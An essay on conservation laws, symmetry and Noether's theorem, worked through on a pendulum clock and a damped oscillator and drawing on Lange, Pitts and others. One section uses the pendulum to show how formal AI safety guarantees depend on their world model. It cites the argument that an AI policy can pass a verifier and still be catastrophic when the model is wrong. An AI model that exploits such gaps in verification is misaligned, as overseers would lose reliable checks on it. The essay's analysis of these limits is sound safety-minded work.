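# Conservation laws and symmetry principles as exceptionless constraints, and as grounds for AI safety guarantees

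## Laws that need hedges and laws that seem not to

Under a conservation law, a measurable quantity such as energy or electric charge can move from place to place but is never created or destroyed. Under a symmetry principle, the laws of physics stay the same when circumstances change in a certain way, such as when an experiment is done a day later or a mile away. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether published a theorem that connects the two. Most laws that scientists use day to day hold only if nothing interferes, but conservation laws and symmetry principles seem to hold regardless, because any interfering process has to obey them too. Philosophers have long argued over whether that is true, and why. More recently, some AI safety researchers have taken a practical interest, because a limit that no interference can break would be a good basis for a safety guarantee.

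Take a pendulum clock with its case open. The bob has a mass of one kilogram, hangs on a light rod one metre long and swings out to 5 degrees on either side. For small swings, the time of one full swing there and back is

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

where $L$ is the length of the rod and $g$ the acceleration of gravity, so $T$ comes to 2.0 seconds. Now a passer-by's elbow catches the bob just as it turns at the right-hand end, and knocks it back towards the middle. Timed from one leftward pass through the middle to the next, that swing takes about 1.8 seconds. The formula has failed.

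Energy conservation still holds when an elbow knocks the pendulum. At 5 degrees the bob is 3.8 millimetres above its lowest point, which gives it about 0.037 joules. If the elbow does 0.020 joules of work on it, the bob has 0.057 joules and climbs to 5.8 millimetres, or 6.2 degrees, at its next turning point. Friction and the clock's drive change these figures slightly, and a careful observer can include them too. Work done by any other disturbance, such as a draught, would be counted in the same way.

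The formula for $T$ is a hedged law, which means it holds only if nothing outside its description interferes. Philosophers usually call this a *ceteris paribus* law, from the Latin for "other things being equal", and find most of their examples outside physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) mentions the economists' rule that, under perfect competition and with supply held constant, a rise in demand for a commodity raises its price. The pendulum formula is derived from Newton's second law, which gives a body's acceleration from its mass and the total force on it. The second law is a dynamical law, meaning that it describes how a system's state changes under given forces or interactions.

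Energy conservation may instead be a constraint, a principle that every possible interaction must obey, whatever the detailed dynamical laws are. In *Explanations by Constraint*, Lange (2023) identifies constraints as principles that would still have held if nature had contained another kind of fundamental force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* gives the symmetries of space and time a similarly wide scope. Physicists intend them to apply to all laws and processes, whereas they introduced some later symmetries to describe particular interactions.

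### How much harm a hedge does

Lange (1993) set out the standard objection to hedged laws as a dilemma, which Earman and Roberts (1999) quote and contest in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*. Without a hedge, the law of demand is false, since a natural disaster or a bout of mass irrationality can upset any market. With the hedge "so long as nothing interferes", it risks meaning only that the price will rise unless it doesn't. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, think the worse problem is testing. If nobody can list what would count as interference, no observation follows from the law, and any apparent failure can be attributed to interference.

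They also think that physics mostly escapes this, because the hedges in physics come from laziness. Lange's example was the law that a heated metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature. It fails if someone hammers on the end of the bar or encases the bar in something rigid. In everyday language the list of exceptions has no obvious end, but in the language of physics one condition covers them all, that no external stresses act on the surface of the bar. The pendulum formula can be treated the same way. It holds for small swings if the only forces on the bob are gravity and the pull of the rod, and the pivot stays still.

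Earman and colleagues also argue that the condition belongs to an application of the theory, not to the laws themselves. Newton's second law still held when the elbow interfered. The result that failed had been derived from the law and a list of forces that left out the elbow. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright disagrees. She holds that even fundamental laws describe behaviour truly only with the qualification that nothing disturbs the arrangement in which they operate. Earman and colleagues seem to be right on this point, since Newton's law concerns the total force, whatever contributes to it.

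If so, the contrast between the pendulum formula and the energy account is less simple than it first looked, because Newton's second law and energy conservation both still hold when an elbow disturbs the pendulum. They differ in how much a person has to know to use them. To predict the bob's motion from Newton's law, one needs every force on the bob. Carl Hempel, whose example of the planets Earman and Roberts discuss, remarked that the condition would have to exclude even "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences". He answered that one can state it in a line, by saying that the total force on each body equals the gravitational pull of the other. That answers the philosophical worry about meaning, but it is less help to someone standing in front of the clock, because a condition that is short to state may be very hard to check. The energy account doesn't predict where the bob will be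 at each moment, but it limits how high the bob can climb, and to find that limit one needs only the energy that the bob started with and the energy that has since reached it.

### Two readings of "energy is conserved"

Textbooks often say that the energy of an isolated system, one that exchanges no energy, matter or charge with its surroundings, stays constant. On this reading the law does not apply directly to the clock, even when nobody bumps it. A falling weight gives the pendulum a small push on each swing, and friction removes that energy again. When the clock runs steadily, the two effects nearly cancel, so the pendulum's energy hardly changes from one swing to the next, even though the pendulum is not isolated.

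The other reading is a balance equation, the statement that a quantity inside a boundary changes only by what crosses the boundary. Draw an imaginary surface around the pendulum. The rate at which the energy inside changes equals the rate at which energy enters minus the rate at which it leaves:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = P_{\text{in}} - P_{\text{out}}$$

Here $E$ is the energy inside the system and each $P$ is a power, or energy per unit of time. The elbow briefly raises $P_{\text{in}}$, while friction contributes to $P_{\text{out}}$ continuously. If both terms are zero, the equation reduces to $dE/dt = 0$, so the textbook statement about isolated systems is a special case of the balance reading.

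Modern physics asks for still more, namely that the equation hold for every region, however small. This is local conservation. Global conservation is the weaker claim that the total over all space stays constant. Pitts (2020), in *Conservation of Energy*, who thinks that philosophers have leaned too long on the school version, explains the difference with two English cities: energy cannot disappear in Cambridge and reappear in Lincoln. A constant total would permit exactly that, provided the two events were simultaneous and equal in size. Local conservation forbids it, because the energy would have to cross every surface in between. In symbols, with $\rho$ for the energy per unit volume at a point and $\mathbf{J}$ for the energy current there,

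$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot\mathbf{J} = 0$$

at every place and every time. The term $\nabla\cdot\mathbf{J}$ measures how fast energy streams away from the point, so the equation states that the energy density falls exactly as fast as energy flows out. Adding up these local statements gives a constant total only if the sum exists. In *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind* (2019), Pitts doubts that it does for the real universe, while the local equations stay meaningful regardless.

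By the standard of Earman and colleagues, "if isolated" is a hedge, though a harmless one, since physics can state in one line what isolation requires. But every clock, laboratory and planet exchanges energy with its surroundings, so a law about strictly isolated systems would cover, at best, the universe as a whole. The balance reading replaces the condition with a term for the energy exchanged. The elbow that bumps the clock is an exception to the pendulum formula, but the balance equation accounts for the energy it transfers. The equation still applies however much the clock is bumped, which is why the balance reading seems to need no hedge.

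Even the local conservation law needs a hedge, because Pitts finds that it holds only where nothing from outside physics acts. Pitts is responding to an argument in the philosophy of mind that goes back to Leibniz in the 1690s. It says that an immaterial soul would violate the conservation of energy if it moved the body, and so no soul does. Pitts replies that this begs the question, since anyone who believes in such souls believes that something from outside physics acts in brains. At those places, the zero on the right of the local equation would be replaced by a source term, a number for the energy that appears without having come from anywhere. The equation would still hold everywhere else. In the clock example, if a ghost replaced the passer-by, the bob would still gain its 0.020 joules, but no energy would cross any surface around it.

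One could hedge the law to say that energy balances unless ghosts intervene. But physicists who treat energy conservation as a constraint mean something stronger. If an elbow knocks a pendulum, the pendulum formula stands, whereas a well-attested ghost would refute the balance equation as they understand it. The equation has content because it could be refuted in this way. Pitts's objection still has force against anyone who assumes the equation holds everywhere, since evidence from steam engines and refrigerators supports it only for those machines. Pitts also points out that a violation could be small and local, and so leave engineering unaffected. It could also go unnoticed for a long time.

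### What a guarantee rests on

In the part of AI research that borrows from formal mathematics, a safety guarantee is closer to a theorem than to an everyday promise. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the most widely discussed account of its parts. A safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically the AI system's surroundings and how the system affects them. Relative to that world model, a verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

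They prefer this to testing because tests also rely on assumptions. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without a human intervening, but that record may stop being informative once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A proof covers every case in the model, including cases that no tester thought of, but not cases that the model leaves out.

Suppose somebody wants a guarantee that the clock's bob never touches the side of the case, which it would strike at 8 degrees. The world model is an undisturbed pendulum that starts at 5 degrees, and the dynamical law implies that the bob never passes 5 degrees. The proof is valid, but it assumes that nothing disturbs the pendulum, and three well-timed knocks of 0.020 joules each would make the bob hit the case.

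Dalrymple and colleagues recognize the danger, and their definition says the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, with a margin of caution if feasible. That is the right demand, but the verifier cannot confirm that a model meets it. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that if an AI agent's whole class of world models is wrong, its policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) make an agent prove before each action that the action respects an agreed rule in every case its model allows, but people must still vouch for the model.

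Experiments can help check whether a model's rules hold in its environment. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) presents a system that learns the rules of small puzzle-like environments by acting in them, then proves results about them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. If a proved result turns out to be false in the environment, a learned rule must be wrong, and further exploration can find it. In a puzzle, this wastes a few moves, but in a chemical plant, it could be dangerous to discover by trial that the model omitted a valve.

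Constraints are appealing because we can apply them without listing everything that might interfere. The bob needs about 0.095 joules to reach 8 degrees and started with 0.037, so at least 0.058 joules must come from outside. This limit holds for elbows, cats, draughts and kinds of push that nobody has thought of, in any order and with any timing.

The limit on the bob's motion does depend on the hook staying in the wall. In *The Parable of the Fallen Pendulum Part 1*, a story on the web forum LessWrong, a physics class calculates a period of about 3.6 seconds for a pendulum and then watches the whole apparatus fall over. One commenter lists the calculation's assumptions, such as a fixed pivot, a string of constant length and no collisions, and wonders where such a list should stop. Energy conservation still holds when the apparatus falls, but the limit on the bob fails, because a bob whose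 hook has given way can hit the bottom of the case without any added energy.

How much a constraint can contribute to a guarantee depends both on whether the principle is exact and on whether it excludes anything people care about. Some principles may hold only to some accuracy, or only for the forces physicists know. Energy conservation might be exact and still allow the clock to run an hour slow. Even with a sound hook, the limit protects the case only if somebody can keep 0.058 joules out of it, which is roughly the energy needed to lift a small apple six centimetres.

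## Noether's theorem, worked through on a damped oscillator

The evidence for energy conservation is partly experimental, such as James Joule's measurements of the heat a paddle wheel produces when it stirs water. The theoretical part is older than Noether. As Pitts recounts, Joseph-Louis Lagrange stated in 1811 that energy stays constant if the potential energy does not depend on time. That condition is important because the balance equation seemed to hold unconditionally, yet its standard derivation depends on one.

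The derivation starts from the Lagrangian, a function of positions, velocities and time. In simple cases it is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. For the clock's pendulum, at small swings and without friction, it is

$$L = \tfrac12 m\dot q^2 - \tfrac12 kq^2$$

where $q$ is the bob's distance from the middle of its arc, $\dot q$ is its velocity, and $k$ measures how strongly gravity pulls it back. (The letter $L$ no longer stands for the length of the rod.) With a one-kilogram bob on a one-metre rod, $k$ is about 9.8 newtons per metre.

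The action is the integral of the Lagrangian over time, from a chosen start to a chosen finish. One can calculate it for any path between the two, including paths that the bob would never follow. The path that the bob does follow makes the action stationary, which means that a very slight change of path leaves the action almost exactly as it was, just as a small step at the bottom of a valley hardly changes a walker's height. A path has this property when it obeys the Euler–Lagrange equation:

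$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot q} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}$$

For the pendulum this works out as $m\ddot q = -kq$, which is Newton's second law.

Energy comes from asking how fast $L$ changes along the actual motion. It can change because the position changes, because the velocity changes, or because $L$ depends on time directly:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}\dot q + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot q}\ddot q + \frac{\partial L}{\partial t}$$

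The Euler–Lagrange equation lets us replace $\partial L/\partial q$ with $\frac{d}{dt}(\partial L/\partial\dot q)$. The terms in $\dot q$ and $\ddot q$ then combine into the time derivative of the product $\dot q\,\partial L/\partial\dot q$, and a rearrangement gives

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial t}, \qquad E = \sum \dot q\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot q} - L$$

where the sum runs over all the coordinates, of which the pendulum has one. Its $E$ is $\frac12 m\dot q^2 + \frac12 kq^2$, the ordinary mechanical energy. Time does not appear in its Lagrangian except through $q$ and $\dot q$, so $\partial L/\partial t$ is zero and $E$ stays constant.

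If the strength of gravity drifted, $k$ would depend on time, and the same formula would give $dE/dt = \frac12\dot k q^2$. If gravity became one per cent stronger while the bob was at its 5-degree turning point, the bob would gain one per cent of its energy, about 0.0004 joules, although nobody had touched it.

### Noether's two theorems

Noether came to the subject when the mathematician David Hilbert asked for her help with a puzzle about energy in Einstein's new theory of gravity. *The Noether theorems in context* (2020) dates her first sketch of what became the second theorem to a postcard of 15 February 1918. *E. Noether's Discovery of the Deep Connection Between Symmetries and Conservation Laws* (Byers, 1998) reports that Felix Klein presented the finished paper to the Göttingen academy that July, presumably because Noether was not a member. She was then working unpaid, and the university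 announced her lectures under Hilbert's name.

The first theorem of Noether (1918), in *Invariant Variation Problems*, covers far more than shifts in time. Take a law that comes from an action, and change times and positions slightly:

$$t \to t + \varepsilon\tau, \qquad q \to q + \varepsilon\xi$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a number that one can make as small as one likes, while $\tau$ and $\xi$ describe the kind of change. If the change leaves the action as it was, for every path and not just the actual one, it is a variational symmetry. Noether's theorem then implies that the quantity

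$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\dot q}(\xi - \dot q\tau) + L\tau$$

stays constant along the actual motion. In 1921 Erich Bessel-Hagen, who owed the idea to Noether, extended the result to changes that alter the action only by terms fixed at the end points. In that case the constant has one more term.

In outline, the proof starts by applying the symmetry to the actual path. Since that path makes the action stationary, any first-order change in the action must come from the two ends, where the new path starts and finishes at slightly different places or times. The finish contributes $\varepsilon$ times the quantity above, and the start contributes the same expression with a minus sign. The symmetry leaves the action unchanged, so the two contributions cancel, and the quantity has the same value at the start and the finish. The start and finish can be any two moments, so the quantity is constant.

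For a shift in time, $\tau = 1$ and $\xi = 0$, and the constant is $-E$. If shifting everything slightly in one direction leaves the action unchanged, the constant is momentum in that direction. If rotating everything through a small angle leaves the action unchanged, the constant is angular momentum. The momentum of the clock's bob is not conserved, because its Lagrangian depends on the bob's displacement from the middle of the swing.

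Noether's theorem has two conditions. The symmetry must be continuous, meaning that it can be applied in arbitrarily small amounts, so a mirror reflection does not qualify. The law must also come from an action. Brown (2020), in *Do symmetries "explain" conservation laws?*, gives Fourier's equation for heat flow as an example of a law that does not, at least in its usual form. The Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow are another example, in most cases.

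Noether's second theorem concerns symmetries that contain an arbitrary function, so the amount of change can differ from one point to the next. Her simplest example is integrals such as the length of a curve, which stays the same however one numbers the points along it. The theorem shows that the equations of such a problem are not independent. For instance, the shortest line between two points on a flat map has two equations, and one follows from the other. Electromagnetism and Einstein's theory of gravity also have symmetries of this sort.

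### Friction

People often shorten the first theorem to "if the laws are the same at all times, energy is conserved". Friction shows why this is too short. Brown considers a body that feels only a drag proportional to its speed:

$$m\ddot q = -b\dot q$$

This equation is the same at all times, so a body launched at one metre per second tomorrow will slow down exactly as it would today. But its kinetic energy decays as $e^{-2bt/m}$.

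The equation as written does not come from an action until both sides are multiplied by $e^{bt/m}$, which gives the Lagrangian $\frac12 m\dot q^2e^{bt/m}$. Moving every path later by a time $\varepsilon$ multiplies the action by $e^{b\varepsilon/m}$. Because this factor is the same for every path, the same paths remain stationary and the equation of motion does not change. But the action does change, so the time shift is not a variational symmetry and the theorem does not apply to it. Leone and Gourieux (2014), in *Classical Noether's theory with application to the linearly damped particle*, find that this happens with linear drag whatever other steady force acts on the particle.

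A pendulum with friction is more interesting, because it has a less obvious symmetry. Disconnect the clock's drive and let the air slow the bob. The Lagrangian, which physicists usually name after Bateman, Caldirola and Kanai, is

$$L = e^{\gamma t}\left(\tfrac12 m\dot q^2 - \tfrac12 kq^2\right)$$

where $\gamma$ measures the strength of the damping. To find the equation of motion, note that $\partial L/\partial\dot q$ is $e^{\gamma t}m\dot q$, and its time derivative is $e^{\gamma t}(m\ddot q + m\gamma\dot q)$. On the other side, $\partial L/\partial q$ is $-e^{\gamma t}kq$. Setting the two equal and dividing by $e^{\gamma t}$ gives the damped oscillator:

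$$m\ddot q + m\gamma\dot q + kq = 0$$

A plain shift in time again fails, because it multiplies the action by $e^{\gamma\varepsilon}$. But both terms in the bracket depend on the square of the size of the swing, so one can cancel that factor by making the swing smaller:

$$t \to t+\varepsilon, \qquad q \to e^{-\gamma\varepsilon/2}q$$

The velocity shrinks by the same factor as the position, the bracket shrinks by $e^{-\gamma\varepsilon}$, and the action comes out exactly as before. For small $\varepsilon$ this symmetry has $\tau = 1$ and $\xi = -\frac12\gamma q$. Putting these into Noether's expression, and dropping an overall minus sign, gives the constant

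$$G = e^{\gamma t}\left(\tfrac12 m\dot q^2 + \tfrac12 kq^2 + \tfrac12 m\gamma q\dot q\right)$$

One can check it by differentiating:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = e^{\gamma t}\left(\dot q + \tfrac12\gamma q\right)\left(m\ddot q + m\gamma\dot q + kq\right) = 0$$

The last bracket is the left-hand side of the equation of motion, so it is zero throughout the swing.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.01 per second and the bob starts from rest at 5 degrees, with 0.0373 joules of energy. After 30 full swings, or about a minute, it has 0.0204 joules left at its turning point. By then $e^{\gamma t}$ has grown to 1.83, and multiplying it by the remaining energy still gives 0.0373. So the conserved quantity $G$ is not the energy, nearly half of which has gone into warming the air. $G$ includes the small term in $q\dot q$ because friction removes energy unevenly, mostly near the middle of the swing, whereas $e^{\gamma t}$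 grows smoothly.

If the elbow knocks the bob at the end of that minute, again adding 0.020 joules, $G$ jumps by 1.83 times as much, or about 0.037 joules, and nearly doubles. A balance equation for $G$ could include a term for the knock, but nothing outside the boundary would lose the $G$ that the bob gained. The elbow loses 0.020 joules of energy and has no $G$ to lose. $G$ also changes over time if somebody closes the case and the trapped air damps the bob more strongly, because the old value of $\gamma$ is then wrong.

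The constancy of $G$ is therefore a hedged law, even though it follows from Noether's theorem as strictly as energy conservation does. Whether a result derived from a symmetry withstands interference depends on how much of the world has that symmetry. The symmetry behind $G$ belongs to one pendulum with one rate of damping. A shift in time, as far as physicists know, is a symmetry of the bob, the elbow and the air taken together, which is why energy that leaves one of them turns up in another.

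Even an undisturbed pendulum has the symmetry behind $G$ only approximately. Leone and Gourieux found four classes of potential for which a damped particle moving along a line has a variational symmetry that acts on time and position alone. The exact potential of a pendulum, which varies with the cosine of its angle, is in none of them, and $G$ is nearly constant only because $\frac12kq^2$ is a good approximation for small swings. Without friction, energy would be constant for any potential that does not change with time. In three dimensions, a damped particle attracted to a fixed centre keeps its rotational symmetry, but the resulting constant is the angular momentum multiplied by $e^{\gamma t}$, so the angular momentum itself decays as $e^{-\gamma t}$.

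Some physicists have objected that the Lagrangian really describes a different system, a body whose mass grows exponentially. *Bateman Oscillators* (2020) replies that it gives the right motion and that the physical energy falls as it should. Bateman also described friction another way, by pairing the oscillator with an imaginary partner that gains energy as the real one loses it. The pair's Lagrangian does not depend directly on time, so a shift in time is a symmetry and there must be a constant. If $y$ is the partner's position, the constant is $m\dot q\dot y + kqy$. *A Time-Dependent Canonical Transformation between Bateman and Doubled Caldirola–Kanai Systems* (2026) warns that this is not the sum of the two mechanical energies. It is zero if the partner starts at rest at its equilibrium position, whatever the real oscillator does.

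Constants of motion are easy to find. *Noether symmetries and first integrals of damped harmonic oscillator* (2022) derives five for this system, though at most two can be independent, because the position and velocity at one moment determine the whole motion. Energy is more useful than these constants because every kind of system has it, and one can add up the amounts.

### From the constant back to the symmetry

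The derivation also works in reverse. For energy, this follows from $dE/dt = -\partial L/\partial t$. If $E$ stays constant on every possible motion, $\partial L/\partial t$ must be zero for every position and velocity, so $L$ does not depend explicitly on time.

For $G$ the reverse derivation takes one more step. Suppose somebody knows only the Lagrangian and the fact that $G$ is constant. On differentiating $G$, they find the equation of motion multiplied by $e^{\gamma t}$ and by the factor $\dot q + \frac12\gamma q$. Leone and Gourieux show that such a factor, apart from its sign, is the amount by which the matching symmetry changes the path at each moment. Here the path changes by

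$$-\varepsilon\dot q - \tfrac12\varepsilon\gamma q$$

The term in $\dot q$ delays the whole motion by $\varepsilon$, and the term in $q$ shrinks it by the factor $e^{-\gamma\varepsilon/2}$. Together they are the symmetry that produced $G$.

Noether included a converse in her 1918 paper, but Brown points out that it proves less than people often assume. She started from an identity that holds for all paths, whereas a conservation law holds only for actual motions. Luis Martínez Alonso in 1979, and Peter Olver independently in 1986, proved the stronger version, which starts from the conservation law. For well-behaved systems, it matches each nontrivial conservation law with a family of equivalent symmetries, and vice versa. Symmetries in the same family can look quite different. For example, the energy of a free particle corresponds both to a shift in time and to the change $q \to q - \varepsilon\dot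 q$ with time left alone. In a separate dispute over whether symmetries explain conservation laws, Brown takes the two-way result as a reason to doubt that they do.

### Influences from outside physics

Pitts applies the two-way result to Leibniz's argument that a soul could not move a body. Many modern philosophers treat that argument as decisive. Daniel Dennett, for example, called the conflict with physics "the inescapable and fatal flaw" of dualism, the view that minds are not physical. But the mathematics shows only that energy balances where and when the laws do not single out particular times. A soul that moved an arm today but did nothing there a century ago would single out times. Noether's theorem does not rule out such a soul. Together with its converse, it implies that energy would not balance in that person's brain while the soul acted.

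Some defenders of souls would rather keep the balance. The philosopher E. J. Lowe suggested in 1992 that a mind might slightly alter a constant of nature inside the brain, such as the charge of the electron, and so steer the body without creating any energy. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, test the idea on a simple field, a quantity $\phi$ that has a value at every point along a line. Its Lagrangian contains the term $-\frac12 k(t,x)\phi^2$, in which $k$ stands for the constant that the mind alters. With $\rho$ for the energy density and $J$ for the energy current, they find

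$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = \frac12\phi^2\frac{\partial k}{\partial t}$$

This is the same result as for the pendulum under drifting gravity, but applied at each point. Energy appears or disappears wherever $k$ is changing and is conserved everywhere else, so Lowe's proposal does not conserve energy after all. C. J. Ducasse proposed in 1960 that energy that vanishes at one place might reappear at another, but that would violate the local conservation equation at both. Cucu and Pitts recommend that believers in souls accept that energy is not conserved where souls act. Leonhard Euler, who first wrote down local conservation laws, seems to have been untroubled by Leibniz's argument and firmly believed that minds move bodies.

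An ordinary disturbance can also make a Lagrangian depend on time. If we describe the elbow only by the force $F(t)$ it exerts, the pendulum's Lagrangian gains a term $F(t)q$, and the bob's mechanical energy changes. But we can extend the description to include the passer-by, whose muscles supply the energy. Physicists expect the extended Lagrangian not to depend directly on time, and the total energy to stay constant. Pitts argues that this remedy fails for a soul. A soul has no Lagrangian to include, so the dependence on time remains however much of the physical world we add.

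Energy conservation therefore holds when a system and whatever disturbs it share a time-independent action. This condition is much less restrictive than the one on the pendulum formula, but no theorem can show that the world meets it. Pitts did find that gravity poses a problem for the idea that souls act on matter. In the simplest model in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019), an outside influence must be the same at every place and time, so a human mind's influence would have to be zero. He adds that the problem may be smaller in more complicated models.

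The rest has to come from experience. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield also rejects Leibniz's argument, but he thinks believers in souls have to show that the gains and losses could be small enough to have escaped notice. That seems fair, because brains are made of the same kinds of particles as steam engines, and someone with no prior belief in souls has good reason to expect energy to balance in both. By Noether's theorem, if the laws governing brains come from an action, any evidence that those laws stay the same from day to day is also evidence that energy balances in them. Likewise, anyone who trusts that the clock's bob cannot reach the side of the case without 0.058 joules from outside is trusting the mathematics and also assuming that gravity will pull on the bob tomorrow as it does today.

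## Conservation laws as limits on what forces there could be

Forces other than gravity also act on the bob. An elbow pushes it through electrical repulsion between the atoms of the skin and those of the metal, and air slows it in much the same way. The limit on the bob's swing therefore depends on electrical forces, and any other forces that could reach the clock, conserving energy too. As far as physicists know, every fundamental force conserves energy. Lange (2012), in *There sweep great general principles which all the laws seem to follow*, asks why forces that differ in range, in strength and in the bodies they act on should all do so.

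Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law for electric charges at rest share the feature that matters. Moving a body from one place to another takes the same amount of work along every path, so a body that returns to its starting place has gained nothing on the way. Newton's second law does not require forces to be like this. Imagine a force that pushes a body anticlockwise round a fixed point, with a strength $cr$ that grows with the distance $r$ from the point. On a circular track of radius $r$, one lap would give the body

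$$W = cr \times 2\pi r = 2\pi cr^2$$

of energy from nowhere, and the next lap would give it the same again. The body would still accelerate exactly as Newton's second law requires.

Perhaps gravity conserves energy because of the gravitational force law and electricity does so because of the electrical one, for no common reason. Energy conservation would then be what Lange calls a coincidence, like two friends turning up in Chicago on the same day on unrelated business. Or perhaps no force that failed to conserve energy could have existed, in which case gravity and electricity conserve it for the same reason, and energy conservation is a constraint. A constraint might also cover only some forces, such as those that can both attract and repel, while the others conserve energy because of their own force laws.

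### The test of an extra force

Lange (2011), in *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*, distinguishes constraints from coincidences by asking whether a conservation law would still have held if there had been another kind of force alongside the known ones. A constraint would still have held, whereas a coincidence might or might not have held, depending on the extra force.

A coincidence in this sense is still a law. Lange contrasts it with the accident that every family on his block has two children, since another family moving in might have had three. Coulomb's law would still have held if there had been more charged bodies. Energy conservation would have too, even as a coincidence, because it would follow from the force laws. To count as a constraint, it would also have to hold under a supposition that the actual laws rule out.

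Physicists have long reasoned about what would have happened under different laws. Lange (2007), in *Laws and meta-laws of nature*, cites Paul Ehrenfest, who showed in 1917 that if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance, planets would eventually have hit the sun or escaped from it. Ehrenfest changed the force law but kept Newton's second law. If energy conservation is a constraint, physicists may likewise keep it when they consider different forces.

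To test whether energy conservation is a constraint, we suppose that there had been an extra force, without specifying which, and consider what it would have been like. Imagining the anticlockwise force does not refute the constraint, because supposing that this force exists means supposing that energy conservation is false, and no law would still have held if that law had been false.

### Explaining without causes

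Suppose the clock's bob is made of steel and hangs in a bucket of water. It displaces about 0.127 litres, and by Archimedes' principle the water pushes it up with a force equal to the weight of that much water, 1.25 newtons. The usual explanation is causal. Pressure rises with depth, so water molecules hit the bottom of the bob harder than the top.

Energy conservation gives the same result without mentioning molecules. Pull the bob up slowly through a distance $d$ with a force $F$. The bob, of mass $M$, gains potential energy $Mgd$. Water flows down to fill the space it leaves, so in effect a bob-shaped parcel of water, of mass $m$, sinks by $d$ and loses $mgd$. If the water is free of friction, the work done equals the net gain:

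$$Fd = Mgd - mgd, \qquad F = Mg - mg$$

In air the pull would have to be $Mg$, near enough, so the water must be supplying $mg$, the weight of the water displaced.

Lange asks whether this derivation explains anything or is only a convenient calculation. The derivation uses only the fact that gravity conserves energy. If energy conservation is a coincidence, it is only a collection of separate facts, such as that gravity conserves energy and that electricity does. Most of these facts have nothing to do with the bucket, and the one about gravity just follows from gravity's own force law.

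A constraint would contribute more, because the explanation from pressure assumes that water left to itself stays still, and Newton's second law does not guarantee that. The law allows a force that sets any liquid circulating from top to bottom and back. The sinking water would lose as much potential energy as the rising water gained, so the energy of motion would come from nowhere. If energy conservation is a constraint, the water stays still because such a force is impossible. If it is a coincidence, one has to check separately that each force acting on water does not stir it.

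Only a constraint can explain a result without citing causes, because only a constraint makes it irrelevant which causes are at work. Lange gives the example of two judges who separately sentence two people to more than five years for possessing 100 kilograms of marijuana. If the law sets a minimum of five years for that amount, explaining the sentences by how each judge weighed the case would be a mistake. Likewise, if energy conservation is a constraint, listing the actual forces does not explain why none of them stirs the water, since any other force would also have left it still. Lange does accept that pressure explains how the water holds the bob up.

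Constraints can support explanations that involve impossible equipment. To calculate how much entropy rises when two ideal gases mix, Josiah Willard Gibbs imagined two membranes that each let through only one of the gases. If each gas has $N$ molecules and slowly expands to twice its volume, it does work $NkT\ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. By energy conservation it must absorb that much heat, so its entropy rises by $Nk\ln 2$. For most pairs of gases, no material could make such membranes. Max Planck remarked in 1891 that such a basic result could hardly depend on whether the membranes were available. Lange agrees, because the laws of thermodynamics would still have held if the forces between molecules had allowed the membranes to exist.

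Lange leaves it to physics to determine whether energy conservation is in fact a constraint. Physicists have sometimes had to give up a supposed constraint, such as the inverse-square rule for forces. Heinrich Hertz said in lectures in 1884 that all known fundamental forces weaken with the square of distance, and that nobody had ever thought this a coincidence. He suggested that they do so because forces act through fields in three-dimensional space, and a field's influence has to cross every surface around its source. Physicists have since found forces that do not follow the rule. Lange also found a gap in Hertz's argument, since a force proportional to $1/(e^{kr}r^2)$, for some constant $k$, would also meet Hertz's condition.

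Philosophers such as Brian Ellis and Alexander Bird hold that laws come from the powers that make things what they are, so a thing that did not repel like charges would not be an electric charge. Lange replies that this view makes every conservation law a coincidence, because the powers of actual things cannot determine what other forces would have been like. It does seem wrong for a theory of what laws are to settle in advance whether conservation laws limit what forces there could be, since physicists have treated that question as open.

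### Symmetries as laws about laws

Energy conservation is a constraint if it follows from a symmetry that every force has to respect. The physicist Eugene Wigner described three levels, from lowest to highest: events, such as the fall of a stone; laws of nature, which connect events; and symmetry principles, which he called "laws which the laws of nature have to obey". Lange develops this idea and calls such principles meta-laws. If it is a meta-law that the laws are the same at all times, then this principle governs gravity and electricity the way the law of gravity governs stones.

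Noether's theorem lets us derive conservation laws from symmetries and symmetries from conservation laws, so it does not show which explains which. Meta-laws are meant to solve this problem. Lange points out that Lagrange and William Rowan Hamilton were explaining conservation laws by symmetries a century before Noether, so he looks beyond her theorem for the reason that symmetries explain conservation laws.

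His main example, which he takes from Wigner, is a world in which force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration. A body there obeys

$$m\dot x = -\frac{df}{dx}$$

where $f$ depends only on position and plays the part of a potential energy. Along the motion,

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{df}{dx}\dot x = -m\dot x^2$$

so $f$ can only fall. The clock's bob would sink to the middle of its arc and stop, because nothing would carry it up the other side. The laws of that world would be the same at all times and in all directions, but energy conservation would fail. Lange concludes that if Newton's second law had been different in this way, the symmetries would have survived and energy conservation would not.

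Some suppositions also favour conservation laws over symmetries. For instance, if the laws made every body move at 5 metres per second in one direction, energy would stay constant but the laws would single out a direction. Lange therefore needs a rule about which suppositions count, and he finds one by considering whole sets of truths. A set is stable if all its members would still have held under every supposition that is logically consistent with the set. The laws of nature form a stable set. Adding an accident makes the set unstable, unless one keeps adding truths until the set contains them all. For example, a rule about how fast a certain car accelerates depends on the car's engine, which depends on the factory.

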